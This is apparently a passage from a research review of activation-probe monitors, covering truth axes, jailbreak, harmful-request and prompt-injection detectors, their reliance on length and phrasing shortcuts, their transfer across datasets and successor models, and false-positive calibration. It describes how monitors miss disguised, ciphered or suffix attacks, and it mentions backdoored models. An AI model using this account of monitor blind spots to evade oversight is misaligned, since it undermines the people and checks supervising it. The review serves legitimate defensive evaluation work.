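Vicidomini mainly asked how much of the difference between truth and falsehood a single axis could capture. The axis was the first principal component of the differences in activations between paired statements such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Vicidomini compared it with logistic regression on the same activations, which came from the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B.

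| Statements | Pairs | AUROC, principal component | AUROC, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| CounterFact, which includes many obscure facts | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 |

The wide gap in the last row does not by itself establish that the direction of truth varies with the subject, though Vicidomini takes it as evidence of this and may be right. Logistic regression also scores each statement along one axis, and it can beat a principal component just by giving less weight to noisy coordinates.

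An axis fitted only to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones such as "The Sun is not a planet", which means it almost always scored false negated statements higher than true ones. An axis fitted to both kinds reached 0.954 on negated statements, so a single axis can handle negation if the training data include it.

Different benchmarks also yield different axes. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted axes to school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models. The science and TruthfulQA axes were close to perpendicular in most of the models, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.30. In the three smallest models, choosing answers with the science axis improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 percentage points over the usual method of picking the answer to which the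 model gives the highest probability. TruthfulQA's own axis improved it by 38 to 45 points.

### Whether activations reveal more than the answer does

When Armstrong and colleagues chose answers by their TruthfulQA axis, accuracy was 72% to 81%, compared with 29% to 40% when they used the model's own probabilities. They take such gains as a sign that a model's activations contain more information about correctness than its answers reflect.

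The comparison favors the axis, because the researchers fitted it to 50 labelled TruthfulQA questions but did not fit the model's own probabilities to any. The axis could also be tracking differences in how people write true and false answers, such as how often they hedge. The advantage disappeared when a model wrote its own answers to trivia questions. Using the science axis to choose among five answers gave an accuracy of 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% for the model's default answers. Armstrong and colleagues blame the change of format, since they had fitted the axis to short, tidy answers.

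Other studies find that much of what a truth probe detects is available without reading activations. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that when models write their own answers, ten simple features of the visible text predict correctness at least as well as a probe. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, studied probes for errors in 14 models and found that controlling for the confidence already visible in the model's output removed 60% of the probes' signal on average.

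Activations sometimes contain information that the model's answer does not. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* includes a task in which an ant follows a series of moves on a grid and the model is given a proposed final position. The proposed position alone does not reveal whether it is correct, and a classifier given only the position scored exactly 0.500. On short routes, the probe scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's own preference between answers. On routes too long for the model to follow, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54. A probe seems to help most when the model has partly worked out the answer but its output does not show it.

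Truth probes may work especially poorly on popular misconceptions. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, not whether the answer is true. They found that false answers based on strong learned associations produce activations much like those of facts. The belief that a broken mirror brings bad luck is presumably such an association. If so, a high score on TruthfulQA is a reason to check how well a classifier could do with the answer text alone.

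### TruthfulQA questions as harmless prompts

Testing a jailbreak monitor on TruthfulQA requires only the questions, not the reference answers. The questions serve as examples of ordinary use, so the monitor should flag none of them.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) includes TruthfulQA among seven harmless datasets. Its monitor scores a prompt's last token along a separate harm axis at each layer, then classifies the prompt by how the scores change across layers. It flagged 2.1% to 2.9% of the TruthfulQA questions, depending on the model. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that its monitor, which also combines several layers, flags about 1% of harmless prompts.

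A monitor that flagged many TruthfulQA questions would clearly raise too many false alarms, but flagging few of them is weaker evidence that a monitor works well on other prompts. Mohammad and Bayazıt's monitor flagged 2.9% to 6.1% of the everyday instructions in Alpaca, and on every model this rate was at least as high as on TruthfulQA. Its F1 score was 92% to 98% on a jailbreak benchmark but only 63% to 75% on ToxicChat, which contains harmful and harmless prompts from real users.

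These are only false-positive rates. No study appears to report a reliable AUROC for telling jailbreaks from TruthfulQA questions, and such a number would be hard to interpret because the two groups differ so much in length.

### How length alone can produce a high score

The median TruthfulQA question is nine words long, or roughly 12 tokens. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts shared online, found that they averaged 555 tokens, about 1.5 times as long as ordinary prompts. That average is more than 40 times the length of the median TruthfulQA question.

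Suppose a "monitor" does nothing but count words, and we test it on five attacks with 12, 150, 300, 420 and 700 words. We can compare them with two sets of harmless prompts:

| Harmless prompts | Lengths in words | AUROC of the word count |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions like those in TruthfulQA | 7, 8, 9, 11, 15 | 0.96 |
| Mixed requests, some with pasted documents | 9, 80, 250, 400, 600 | 0.60 |

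The attacks and the monitor are the same in both rows. Against the short questions, the attack is longer in 24 of the 25 pairs, all except the 12-word attack against the 15-word question. Against the mixed requests, the attack is longer in 15 pairs. A user who pasted a 600-word report would set off almost any alarm based on length, and the same alarm would miss a short attack.

A linear probe can rely on prompt length without being given the word count, just as it can learn to detect final punctuation instead of harm. It can also rely on format, since TruthfulQA consists mostly of single questions, whereas jailbreaks often contain instructions, stories or several paragraphs. A probe that recognized short questions could get an excellent AUROC without representing anything about attacks.

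### Controls for a fair test

The simplest control is to report how well length alone separates the two groups. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a model knows the answer to a question. Question length alone had an AUROC of at most 0.58. The researchers then resampled the questions so that the known and unknown groups had similar lengths. In the largest model, Gemma-4-31B, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.890 to 0.831 after resampling, so most of the signal did not come from length.

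Jailbreak prompts can't be matched for length by resampling if the harmless prompts are all TruthfulQA questions, because hardly any of those questions are long enough. The test needs longer harmless prompts, which should have the same format as the attacks. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) uses attacks and harmless data with very different formats. The attacks are harmful requests rewritten by automated methods, while the harmless data come from QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question, and CodeXGlue, a collection of programming tasks. A classifier could separate much of this data by recognizing the type of task.

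One way to match format is to place harmful and harmless requests inside the same jailbreak template, as Luo and colleagues did. This suits a monitor for harmful requests but not one for jailbreaks, because the template is what a jailbreak monitor should detect. For a jailbreak monitor, the harmless group should contain ordinary prompts that resemble jailbreaks. Ordinary requests for the model to play a character may be a good source, since *Do Anything Now* found that most of the jailbreaks it examined were close in meaning to such requests.

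A related control removes the attack but keeps the request. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that one published set of suffix attacks repeated a single request with different suffixes. The researchers built a new set with 850 distinct requests and tested the detectors on them with and without the suffix, which shows whether a detector responds to the suffix or to the harmful request.

The harmless group also needs hard benign prompts. Nikolenko and colleagues attribute their detector's collapse to such prompts, which include a request to explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste and one for a fictional biography of an identity thief. *Beyond AUROC* uses everyday instructions and real user conversations as easy cases, and adds hard harmless prompts from OR-Bench. Even with these controls, a monitor should have to outperform a classifier that reads only the text. This comparison matters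 for harmful-request data in general.

### A truth axis is not a jailbreak axis

Even a perfect truth axis would be a poor jailbreak monitor, because a statement's truth doesn't determine whether it is harmful. A truth axis should score accurate instructions for emptying a neighbor's bank account as true, although a harm axis should score them as dangerous. The claim that breaking a mirror brings bad luck is false but harmless. Before the model replies, there may be nothing for a truth axis to score, because a request is neither true nor false. TruthfulQA also counts "No comment" as a truthful answer, so a model that gave it to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness.

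Some research treats false and harmful output as one problem. *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for detecting and correcting "undesirable" text, and gives harmful and toxic output as motivating examples. Its main tests use TruthfulQA, where the undesirable answers are the false ones. Good results on TruthfulQA are evidence that the method reduces falsehoods, but not that it would detect a jailbreak. Likewise, a monitor that reliably detects jailbreaks may be useless for finding false answers.

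The two kinds of axis may also differ in how much information they add beyond the visible text. In small models, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved predictions of whether an answer would be correct by at most about three percentage points over the best prompt-based predictor. For predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up, the gain over a classifier based on the prompt's words was 7.4 points. The paper's explanation is that the model itself decides whether to refuse, so its activations must encode that decision in some form. Whether an answer is correct depends on the outside world, and the model may not represent it at all.

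## How accuracy holds on new prompts and new models

Monitors for harmful requests usually score highest when the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. Any quirk that separates the harmful dataset from the harmless one during training, such as punctuation or typical length, will separate them in the test too.

In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) tested a nonlinear probe on Llama-3.1-8B. The probe is a six-layer neural network that reads the last token's activation at the model's last layer. It has 12.6 million parameters, less than 0.2% as many as the model. They trained and tested it separately on each of three datasets, and its F1 scores were 99% on WildJailbreak, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0.

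The 99% on WildJailbreak comes from plainly worded prompts, not jailbreaks. The dataset also contains adversarial prompts, but Khatri and colleagues left them out because they wanted to classify intent. On AEGIS, the probe did slightly better than WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model built to classify harmful text, which scored 82%. That comparison probably favors the probe, since its training prompts came from AEGIS.

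### Probes trained on one pair of datasets

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied seven chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a classifier on the last token's activation at the last layer. They first trained and tested it on the same pair of datasets, one harmful and one harmless, and accuracy was similarly high, at above 98%.

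They then tested the probes on datasets not used in training. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The test sets were Dolly, which contains everyday instructions, and the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench. The table shows the share of each test set that the probes flagged, for six of the 14 combinations of model and training data.

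| Model | Harmful training prompts | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

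Across all 14 combinations, the probes flagged between 0% and 31% of the HarmBench requests and between 0.4% and 43% of the AdvBench requests. They did not perform consistently better on larger models, and they did worse on the 70-billion-parameter Llama than on the 8-billion one.

These are detection rates at the classifier's default threshold, so part of the drop could be a shift in scores that a lower threshold would correct. The Dolly results suggest that such a shift isn't the whole explanation, because in nine of the 14 combinations the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful requests than of Dolly's harmless ones, which is worse than flagging prompts at random. Wang and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it's unclear how many of the missed requests a lower threshold would catch.

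Wang and colleagues ran three further experiments to examine what the probes had learned. In the first, they trained simple classifiers using only the frequencies of words and short word sequences in each prompt. These classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%, on test prompts from the training datasets. Testing a probe on prompts from its training datasets therefore can't show whether it represents harm or has learned vocabulary.

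In the second experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. After GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions, the probes flagged at most 17% of them, so the phrasing had evidently triggered many of the false alarms. Wang and colleagues did not reword the harmful originals in the same way, so it is unclear whether the probes would still have flagged them after rewording.

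In the third experiment, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe but alarming-sounding prompts.

The models did much better than the probes when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether a prompt was harmful. Three of the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each of four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench, so the models could make the distinction.

### How much the experimental design explains

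Wang and colleagues read the last layer, but that choice does not seem to account for the failure. When they repeated one of their tests at the first, middle and last layers of three models, probes at the middle layer flagged 32% to 46% of AdvBench, compared with 34% to 43% at the last layer. They tried only one middle layer per model, though, and the last layer may not be the best one. Nikolenko and colleagues found that their uncertainty-based score worked best at intermediate layers and got worse at the final one.

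The training data are a more serious limitation. Each probe learned from at most 500 prompts in one harmful dataset and 500 in one harmless dataset. The data included no harmless requests phrased like harmful ones, so training did not penalize a probe for relying on phrasing. The experiments show what a classifier learns from such data, but the activations may contain much more information.

Doda's results support this explanation. Doda's probes also read only the last token, and one of the three models was again Llama-3.1-8B, but the training prompts came from a different collection. The probes detected 99.2% to 99.8% of AdvBench prompts and 96.2% to 100% of HarmBench prompts, which shows that a linear readout of the final token can detect unfamiliar harmful requests. They were far from reliable in other respects, since they raised false alarms on XSTest and missed some jailbreaks.

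A much larger test gave less favorable results. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary use. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in text an AI agent will read, such as an email. Fomin trained linear probes on all but one dataset, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The table compares the pooled results with those from ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing.

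| Model | AUROC, shared datasets | AUROC, unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Broader training data therefore helps a great deal, but detection can still be low. On Llama, Fomin's probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench when it was the unseen dataset, at least twice the rate that Wang and colleagues found for that model, but only 42.8% of HarmBench. Some of the difference from Doda's result may come from the token position at which the probe reads activations. When Fomin moved the probe from the last token of the user's message to the last token before the reply, detection on HarmBench rose to 65%. The same move cut detection on a set of email-based prompt injections from 71% to 29%, so neither position was better on both datasets.

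Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network did not close the gap either. On Llama, the network's AUROC on unseen datasets was 0.841, compared with 0.912 for the linear probe. A nonlinear probe like the one from Khatri and colleagues can score excellently on data from the same source as its training data and still transfer worse than a simpler probe.

One reason for the gap is that the datasets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a classifier to name a prompt's source dataset from Llama's activations, and it was right 89% of the time. Eleven of the 17 datasets in the main results are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognizing one of them is enough to label its prompts. This can't be the only reason, because accuracy also dropped by 12.5 percentage points on a group of five datasets that contain both harmful and harmless prompts.

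It is hard to predict how much a probe's accuracy will drop on any particular dataset. Probes detected 98.9% of one set of prompt injections on Llama-3.1-8B and none of them on the smallest Qwen model, although the probes for both models had near-perfect scores in cross-validation.

Wang and colleagues' lowest figures therefore overstate how badly probes generalize, because few developers would train a monitor on a single pair of small datasets. The larger test still supports their main warning that a probe's score on prompts from the same sources as its training data is a poor guide to its accuracy on prompts from new sources.

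### Comparing a probe with the words of the prompt

XSTest is a fair test of whether a probe adds information beyond vocabulary because its safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words. Tsatsos used it to compare probes on four base models, which have not yet had chat training, with classifiers that used only the text. Each test group contained types of prompt absent from the training data.

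The best text-only classifier, which counted sequences of three to five characters, had an AUROC of 0.728. Counting single words gave 0.679, and using only the prompt's length gave 0.508, close to chance. The probes reached 0.878 to 0.931 and beat the best text-only classifier in every test group for every model. This is good evidence against the strongest reading of Wang and colleagues' results, that probes do little more than count words.

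Tsatsos then tested the same probes, trained only on XSTest's 450 prompts, on 1,319 hard benign prompts and 655 toxic ones from OR-Bench, plus 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The last three columns give the share of each group that the probes flagged at their default threshold.

| Base model | XSTest AUROC | OR-Bench AUROC | Toxic | Hard benign | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% | 3% |
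| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% | 0% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – | – |

The probes' advantage over the text shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. On Llama it was small enough to be due to chance. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the hard benign prompts, so they seem to respond partly to whether a request sounds harmful. OR-Bench's own moderation process assigned the labels, so some of these false alarms may be debatable, but it is unlikely that a third of the benign prompts are mislabeled.

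Replacing the hard benign prompts with the Alpaca instructions, while keeping the same probes and OR-Bench toxic prompts, raised the AUROC to between 0.944 and 0.998. A developer who tested only against ordinary instructions would have concluded that the probes were nearly perfect.

Scores also shifted between the two datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

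A language model trained to classify harmful text is a stronger text-only baseline than word counts. Fomin compared one such model, Llama Guard, with a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, always testing the probe on unseen datasets. At similar false-positive rates (3.7% for the probe and 3.0% for Llama Guard), Llama Guard detected 97% of plainly harmful requests and the probe detected 65%. For jailbreaks, Llama Guard detected 29% and the probe 60%. Reading activations thus seems to help most when an attacker has disguised the request, although this may not hold for attacks designed to defeat a probe.

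### Reusing a probe on a successor model

Developers replace their models often, and collecting labelled prompts for each new version takes work. To test whether an old probe would still function, Tsatsos applied each base model's probe, unchanged, to two successors, the developer's own chat model and a distilled model. The company DeepSeek had made the distilled model by training the base model on reasoning written by R1, DeepSeek's stronger model.

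To see whether the harm axis had moved, Tsatsos computed the difference between the mean activations on unsafe and safe prompts in each model. The successors' axes had rotated by 17° to 35° from the base model's. The expected loss of accuracy from this rotation can be estimated in two steps.

The first step converts AUROC into a distance. Suppose the scores of benign prompts and attacks follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, and the two averages are d′σ apart, so that d′ is the separation in standard deviations. If we draw one attack and one benign prompt at random, the difference between their scores has an average of d′σ. Its variance is σ² + σ² = 2σ², which gives a standard deviation of σ√2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

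AUROC = Φ(d′σ / σ√2) = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An AUROC of 0.5 corresponds to d′ = 0, and an AUROC of 0.95 to d′ = 2.33.

The second step adds the rotation. Suppose the activations of each group form a round cloud, with the same spread in every direction. The best axis for the new model runs from one average to the other. An old axis at an angle θ to it picks up only a fraction cos θ of the distance between the averages, while the spread along it stays the same. The separation is therefore

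d′(old probe) = d′(new probe) × cos θ

After a 30° rotation, the old probe keeps 87% of the separation, because cos 30° is 0.87. If a new probe would have a separation of 2.33 and an AUROC of 0.95, the old probe would have a separation of 2.01 and an AUROC of 0.92. Even under these assumptions, a 30° rotation lowers the AUROC only modestly, but a 60° rotation would lower it to 0.79.

The distilled models lost less than this. In the table, the predicted share is cos θ, and the last column gives the share of the new probe's separation that the old probe kept on XSTest.

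| Base model | Old probe on base | Old probe on distilled | New probe on distilled | Rotation | Predicted share | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 82% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 82% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 86% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 86% | 95% |

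The share kept exceeds the prediction in all four rows, but the gap is larger than its margin of error only for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the gap is 16 percentage points and the margin is 13. Other results also suggest the prediction is too low. In the Gemma-3 pair that Llorente-Saguer studied, the base model's axis lay 73° from the chat model's. Even if the chat model's own axis had an AUROC of 0.99, the formula would predict only 0.75 for the base model's axis on the chat model, but the measured value was 0.92.

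The prediction fails because activations vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose an old probe reads one direction, along which the groups' averages are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 1. In the successor, the averages also differ by 1.15 along a second, perpendicular direction, so the line between them has rotated by 30°. If the standard deviation along the second direction is also 1, a new probe that uses both directions could reach a separation of 2.31, and the old probe's 2 is 87% of that. If the standard deviation along the second direction is 3, the extra noise would limit a new probe to 2.04, and the old probe's 2 is 98% of that. Tsatsos rescaled each coordinate before measuring the angles, but correlations between coordinates can still leave some directions noisier than others.

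In both versions of this example, the old probe's separation stays at 2. After the rotation, it misses only the improvement that a new probe would have gained. The real models showed a similar pattern, and in most successors the classes were slightly easier to separate than in the base model. The old probe's AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest across all eight successors, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

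The rotation is also weak evidence of a change specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 other axes from labels unrelated to harm, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts.

Even with a stable AUROC, the monitor's threshold would need resetting for the distilled models, which takes fewer labels than training a new probe. At their original thresholds, the old probes flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's hard benign prompts on those models, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. Detection losses can also be concentrated at low false-positive rates, as they were in Llorente-Saguer's Gemma-3 pair, and Tsatsos did not measure detection at such rates.

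A probe may also keep working after someone fine-tunes the model to evade safeguards. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on versions of Llama-3.1-8B that they had fine-tuned to understand several simple ciphers. A probe trained on the original model had an AUROC of about 0.99 on encoded requests to the fine-tuned versions, nearly as high as on plain text, but only about 0.60 on the original model, which could not decode the ciphers. A probe of this kind can detect harmful intent only if the model's activations represent it, but a model that can't decode a request is also unlikely to fulfil it.

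These successors all share a base model with the model the probe was originally trained on. Tsatsos cites an Anthropic study of deliberately backdoored models in which an axis carried over between models with the same base but not between models with different bases. A developer who trains a new base model will probably need a new probe.

### Fixes that do not change the training prompts

Fomin tried seven existing general-purpose methods to stop a classifier from relying on the source of its data, including giving some prompts more weight and penalizing features that reveal the source dataset. Their effect on unseen datasets ranged from a loss of 1.75 percentage points to a gain of 0.7, far too little to close the gap.

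The worst result came from removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the dataset directions must also carry information about harm. Removing them raised accuracy on one set of prompt injections by 21 points and lowered it on another by 34. If information about the dataset and information about harm overlap in this way, no simple projection can remove the first and keep the second.

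A more successful approach builds on the observation that models can classify a prompt well when asked. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) adds a short instruction after the user's message that tells the model to label the input as malicious or benign, and reads the probe at the end of that instruction. This is a form of the prompted probing that Tillman and Mossing introduced. The system reuses the model's computation for the message, processes 29 extra tokens and then discards them, so the reply to the user does not change.

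David and Fomin tested three models on nine datasets containing harmful prompts, leaving each dataset out of training in turn. The table gives the average gain in AUROC and, for two of the datasets, the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate without and with the instruction.

| Model | Average AUROC gain | HarmBench detection | WildJailbreak detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.038 | 24% → 45% | 18% → 43% |
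| Gemma-4-12B | 0.032 | 17% → 62% | 8% → 35% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.006 | 31% → 47% | 12% → 19% |

The gains at this strict threshold are large, but the monitor still misses more than half of the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak on every model. The instruction can also reduce detection, which fell from 15% to almost zero on one set of prompt injections for Qwen.

Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved AUROC about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign". At a false-positive rate of 1%, the meaningful labels were clearly better on Llama and Gemma. Using an off-topic sentence instead of the instruction barely improved AUROC on Llama, and on Gemma it improved AUROC less than the label instructions did.

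David and Fomin suggest that the instruction makes the harm axes of different datasets point in more similar directions. On Gemma, the axes' average cosine similarity was 0.18 without the instruction and 0.90 with it. This does not explain the largest of the three gains, which was on Llama, because an axis built from other datasets already separated an unseen dataset well there without the instruction, with an AUROC of 0.93.

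### Training against shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to add harmless examples that contain the shortcut, so the probe can no longer use it. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested this on six open models acting as agents in simulated banking, office, messaging and travel applications. The probe reads the model's activations just before the agent acts and is meant to detect whether the agent has just read an injected instruction.

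In the usual training data, the negative examples are other moments from the same attacked conversations. Kale and Vishwanath found that this lets a classifier tell positive from negative examples without access to the model. Using only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, it had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, close to the 0.97 to 1.00 of standard probes.

Two kinds of negative example were added for each attack. One is the same point in the same task without the injection, so that position would not reveal an attack. The other has the injection's formatting but contains a harmless notice. Plain-text attacks were also added as positive examples, so that formatting alone would not reveal an attack.

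The table gives the median share of each kind of test case that the probes flagged at the default threshold. In the "new" columns, the probe's training data did not include the application.

| Test case | Standard, familiar | Retrained, familiar | Standard, new | Retrained, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
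| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The third row is the most convincing because neither probe had been trained on instructions of that kind, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. The improvement came mainly from the new training data. When Kale and Vishwanath trained the improved classifier on the old examples, it still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications.

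Each addition mainly fixed the shortcut it targeted. When only twins were added, the probe flagged 22% of twins but 89% of look-alikes. When only look-alikes were added, it flagged 12% of look-alikes but 37% of twins. A developer therefore has to know or guess which shortcuts are present, and the probe will keep using any they miss.

In new applications, the retrained probe missed many more plain-text attacks at the default threshold, largely because all of its scores were lower in those applications. It ranked plain-text attacks above their clean twins better than the standard probe did, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78, so a threshold suited to the new application could catch some of the attacks it missed.

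These results are the best answer to Wang and colleagues so far. They show that a linear classifier that reads one token can learn to ignore phrasing and format if these don't predict the label in its training data. For jailbreak monitors, the equivalent training examples would be harmless requests inside jailbreak templates and benign prompts that share their wording with harmful ones. No one has yet shown that such examples would bring a similar improvement on unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak, where probes for attack success have transferred poorly.

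He et al. changed the probes' training objective rather than the training examples. The probes monitor conversations about biological and chemical weapons, where harmless discussions between experts use many of the same terms as dangerous ones. The highest-scoring stretch of text dominated the result in earlier probes of this type, so a single technical term could set off an alarm.

The new objective averages token scores over 16-token windows, then takes the mean of the eight highest window averages. It also penalizes scores that vary sharply within a harmless conversation. In tests on biological topics, He and colleagues report a detection rate 35.55% higher than that of strong earlier probes at a 1% false-positive rate.

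Averaging eight windows gives only limited protection against a single extreme token. A new window begins at every token, so neighboring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, and one extreme token can raise all eight. Requiring windows that do not overlap would be a stricter test of whether the evidence is spread through the conversation. He et al. acknowledge that the probe still makes errors on long expert conversations full of technical terms.

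### Accuracy across subjects and languages

He and colleagues' method scored 1.6 to 7.9 points higher than the probe it builds on for chemical topics, depending on the model, but only 0.3 to 1.1 points higher on a general collection of high-stakes conversations. The score is a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-positive rates. The high-stakes conversations were about a tenth as long, so there was less text in which evidence could build up.

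Whether the probe outperformed a language model fine-tuned as a classifier also varied by subject, so testing on one subject would have been misleading about the other two. On Llama-3.1-8B, both scored about 82% on biology. The probe scored higher on chemistry (76% against 66%) and lower on the general collection (67% against 74%).

In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to small models on a wider range of subjects, using 500 prompts per subject. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, F1 was 0.99 for finance, 0.98 for law and 0.93 for education, but about 0.80 for social media messages and 0.75 for ToxiGen, a dataset of hate speech that mostly avoids explicit slurs.

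They also trained probes in 16 languages, with 200 prompts in each. On the same model, F1 ranged from 0.75 for Arabic to 0.84 for German, with Russian and Hindi near the lower end. The lower scores are not far above the 0.67 that a monitor would get by flagging everything if half of the test prompts are unsafe. Such a monitor would detect every unsafe prompt, and half of its alarms would be correct.

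Ermellino and colleagues fitted a new axis, at a newly chosen layer, for every subject and language, and tested it on prompts from the same source. Their results show that a few hundred labelled prompts are often enough to build a probe for a new setting. They do not show that one direction works everywhere, although the title suggests it. An operator whose labelled prompts are all in English would need a different test, one that applies a probe trained on English to requests in Arabic or Hindi.

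## Choosing an alarm threshold for real traffic

A probe scores every prompt, and the operator has to choose the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. Nobody knows what future attacks will look like, so the usual method sets this threshold using only benign prompts. The operator decides what share of them the monitor may flag, called the false-positive budget, and sets the threshold at the score that only this share exceeds.

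### The threshold as a quantile

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues state the rule formally in *Beyond AUROC*. If s(x) is the score of prompt x, C is the calibration set and α is the budget, the threshold is

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores {s(x) : x in C}

The monitor flags any prompt that scores above the threshold τ. To flag at most 1% of 1,000 calibration prompts, the operator sets τ at the eleventh-highest score, which leaves ten prompts above it.

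So few prompts decide where the threshold falls that the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.55% to 1.8%, even if the 1,000 prompts are a random sample of the traffic.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works out how many benign examples an operator needs to be confident of staying within the budget. Suppose the operator takes the most cautious option and sets τ at the highest of m benign scores. The true false-positive rate can exceed α only if all m examples happened to miss the top-scoring share α of benign traffic, which has a probability of (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this probability at or below δ, the operator needs

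m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), certifying a threshold takes at least 59 benign examples for a 5% false-positive budget, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. With only that many, the threshold has to be set at the highest benign score, which may miss most attacks. More examples allow a lower threshold. In one of Gao's tests, 372 benign examples were enough to certify the twelfth-highest score for a 5% budget. Another test had only 23, too few to certify even a 10% budget.

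The calculation assumes that the calibration examples come from the same distribution as the traffic. When Gao tested monitors on AI agents exposed to prompt injections, thresholds meant to allow at most 10% false alarms produced false alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. Rates that high would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution.

### How a high AUROC can hide a low detection rate

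AUROC compares attacks with all benign prompts, whereas a strict threshold depends only on the highest-scoring ones. In the earlier normal-curve model, where d′ is the separation between the two groups in standard deviations,

detection rate = Φ(d′ − z), where z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α)

Here z is how far the threshold lies above the benign average, in standard deviations. It is 1.64 for an allowed false-positive rate of 5%, 2.33 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%.

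| AUROC | Detection at 5% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 therefore misses half of all attacks at a 1% budget, even with well-behaved scores.

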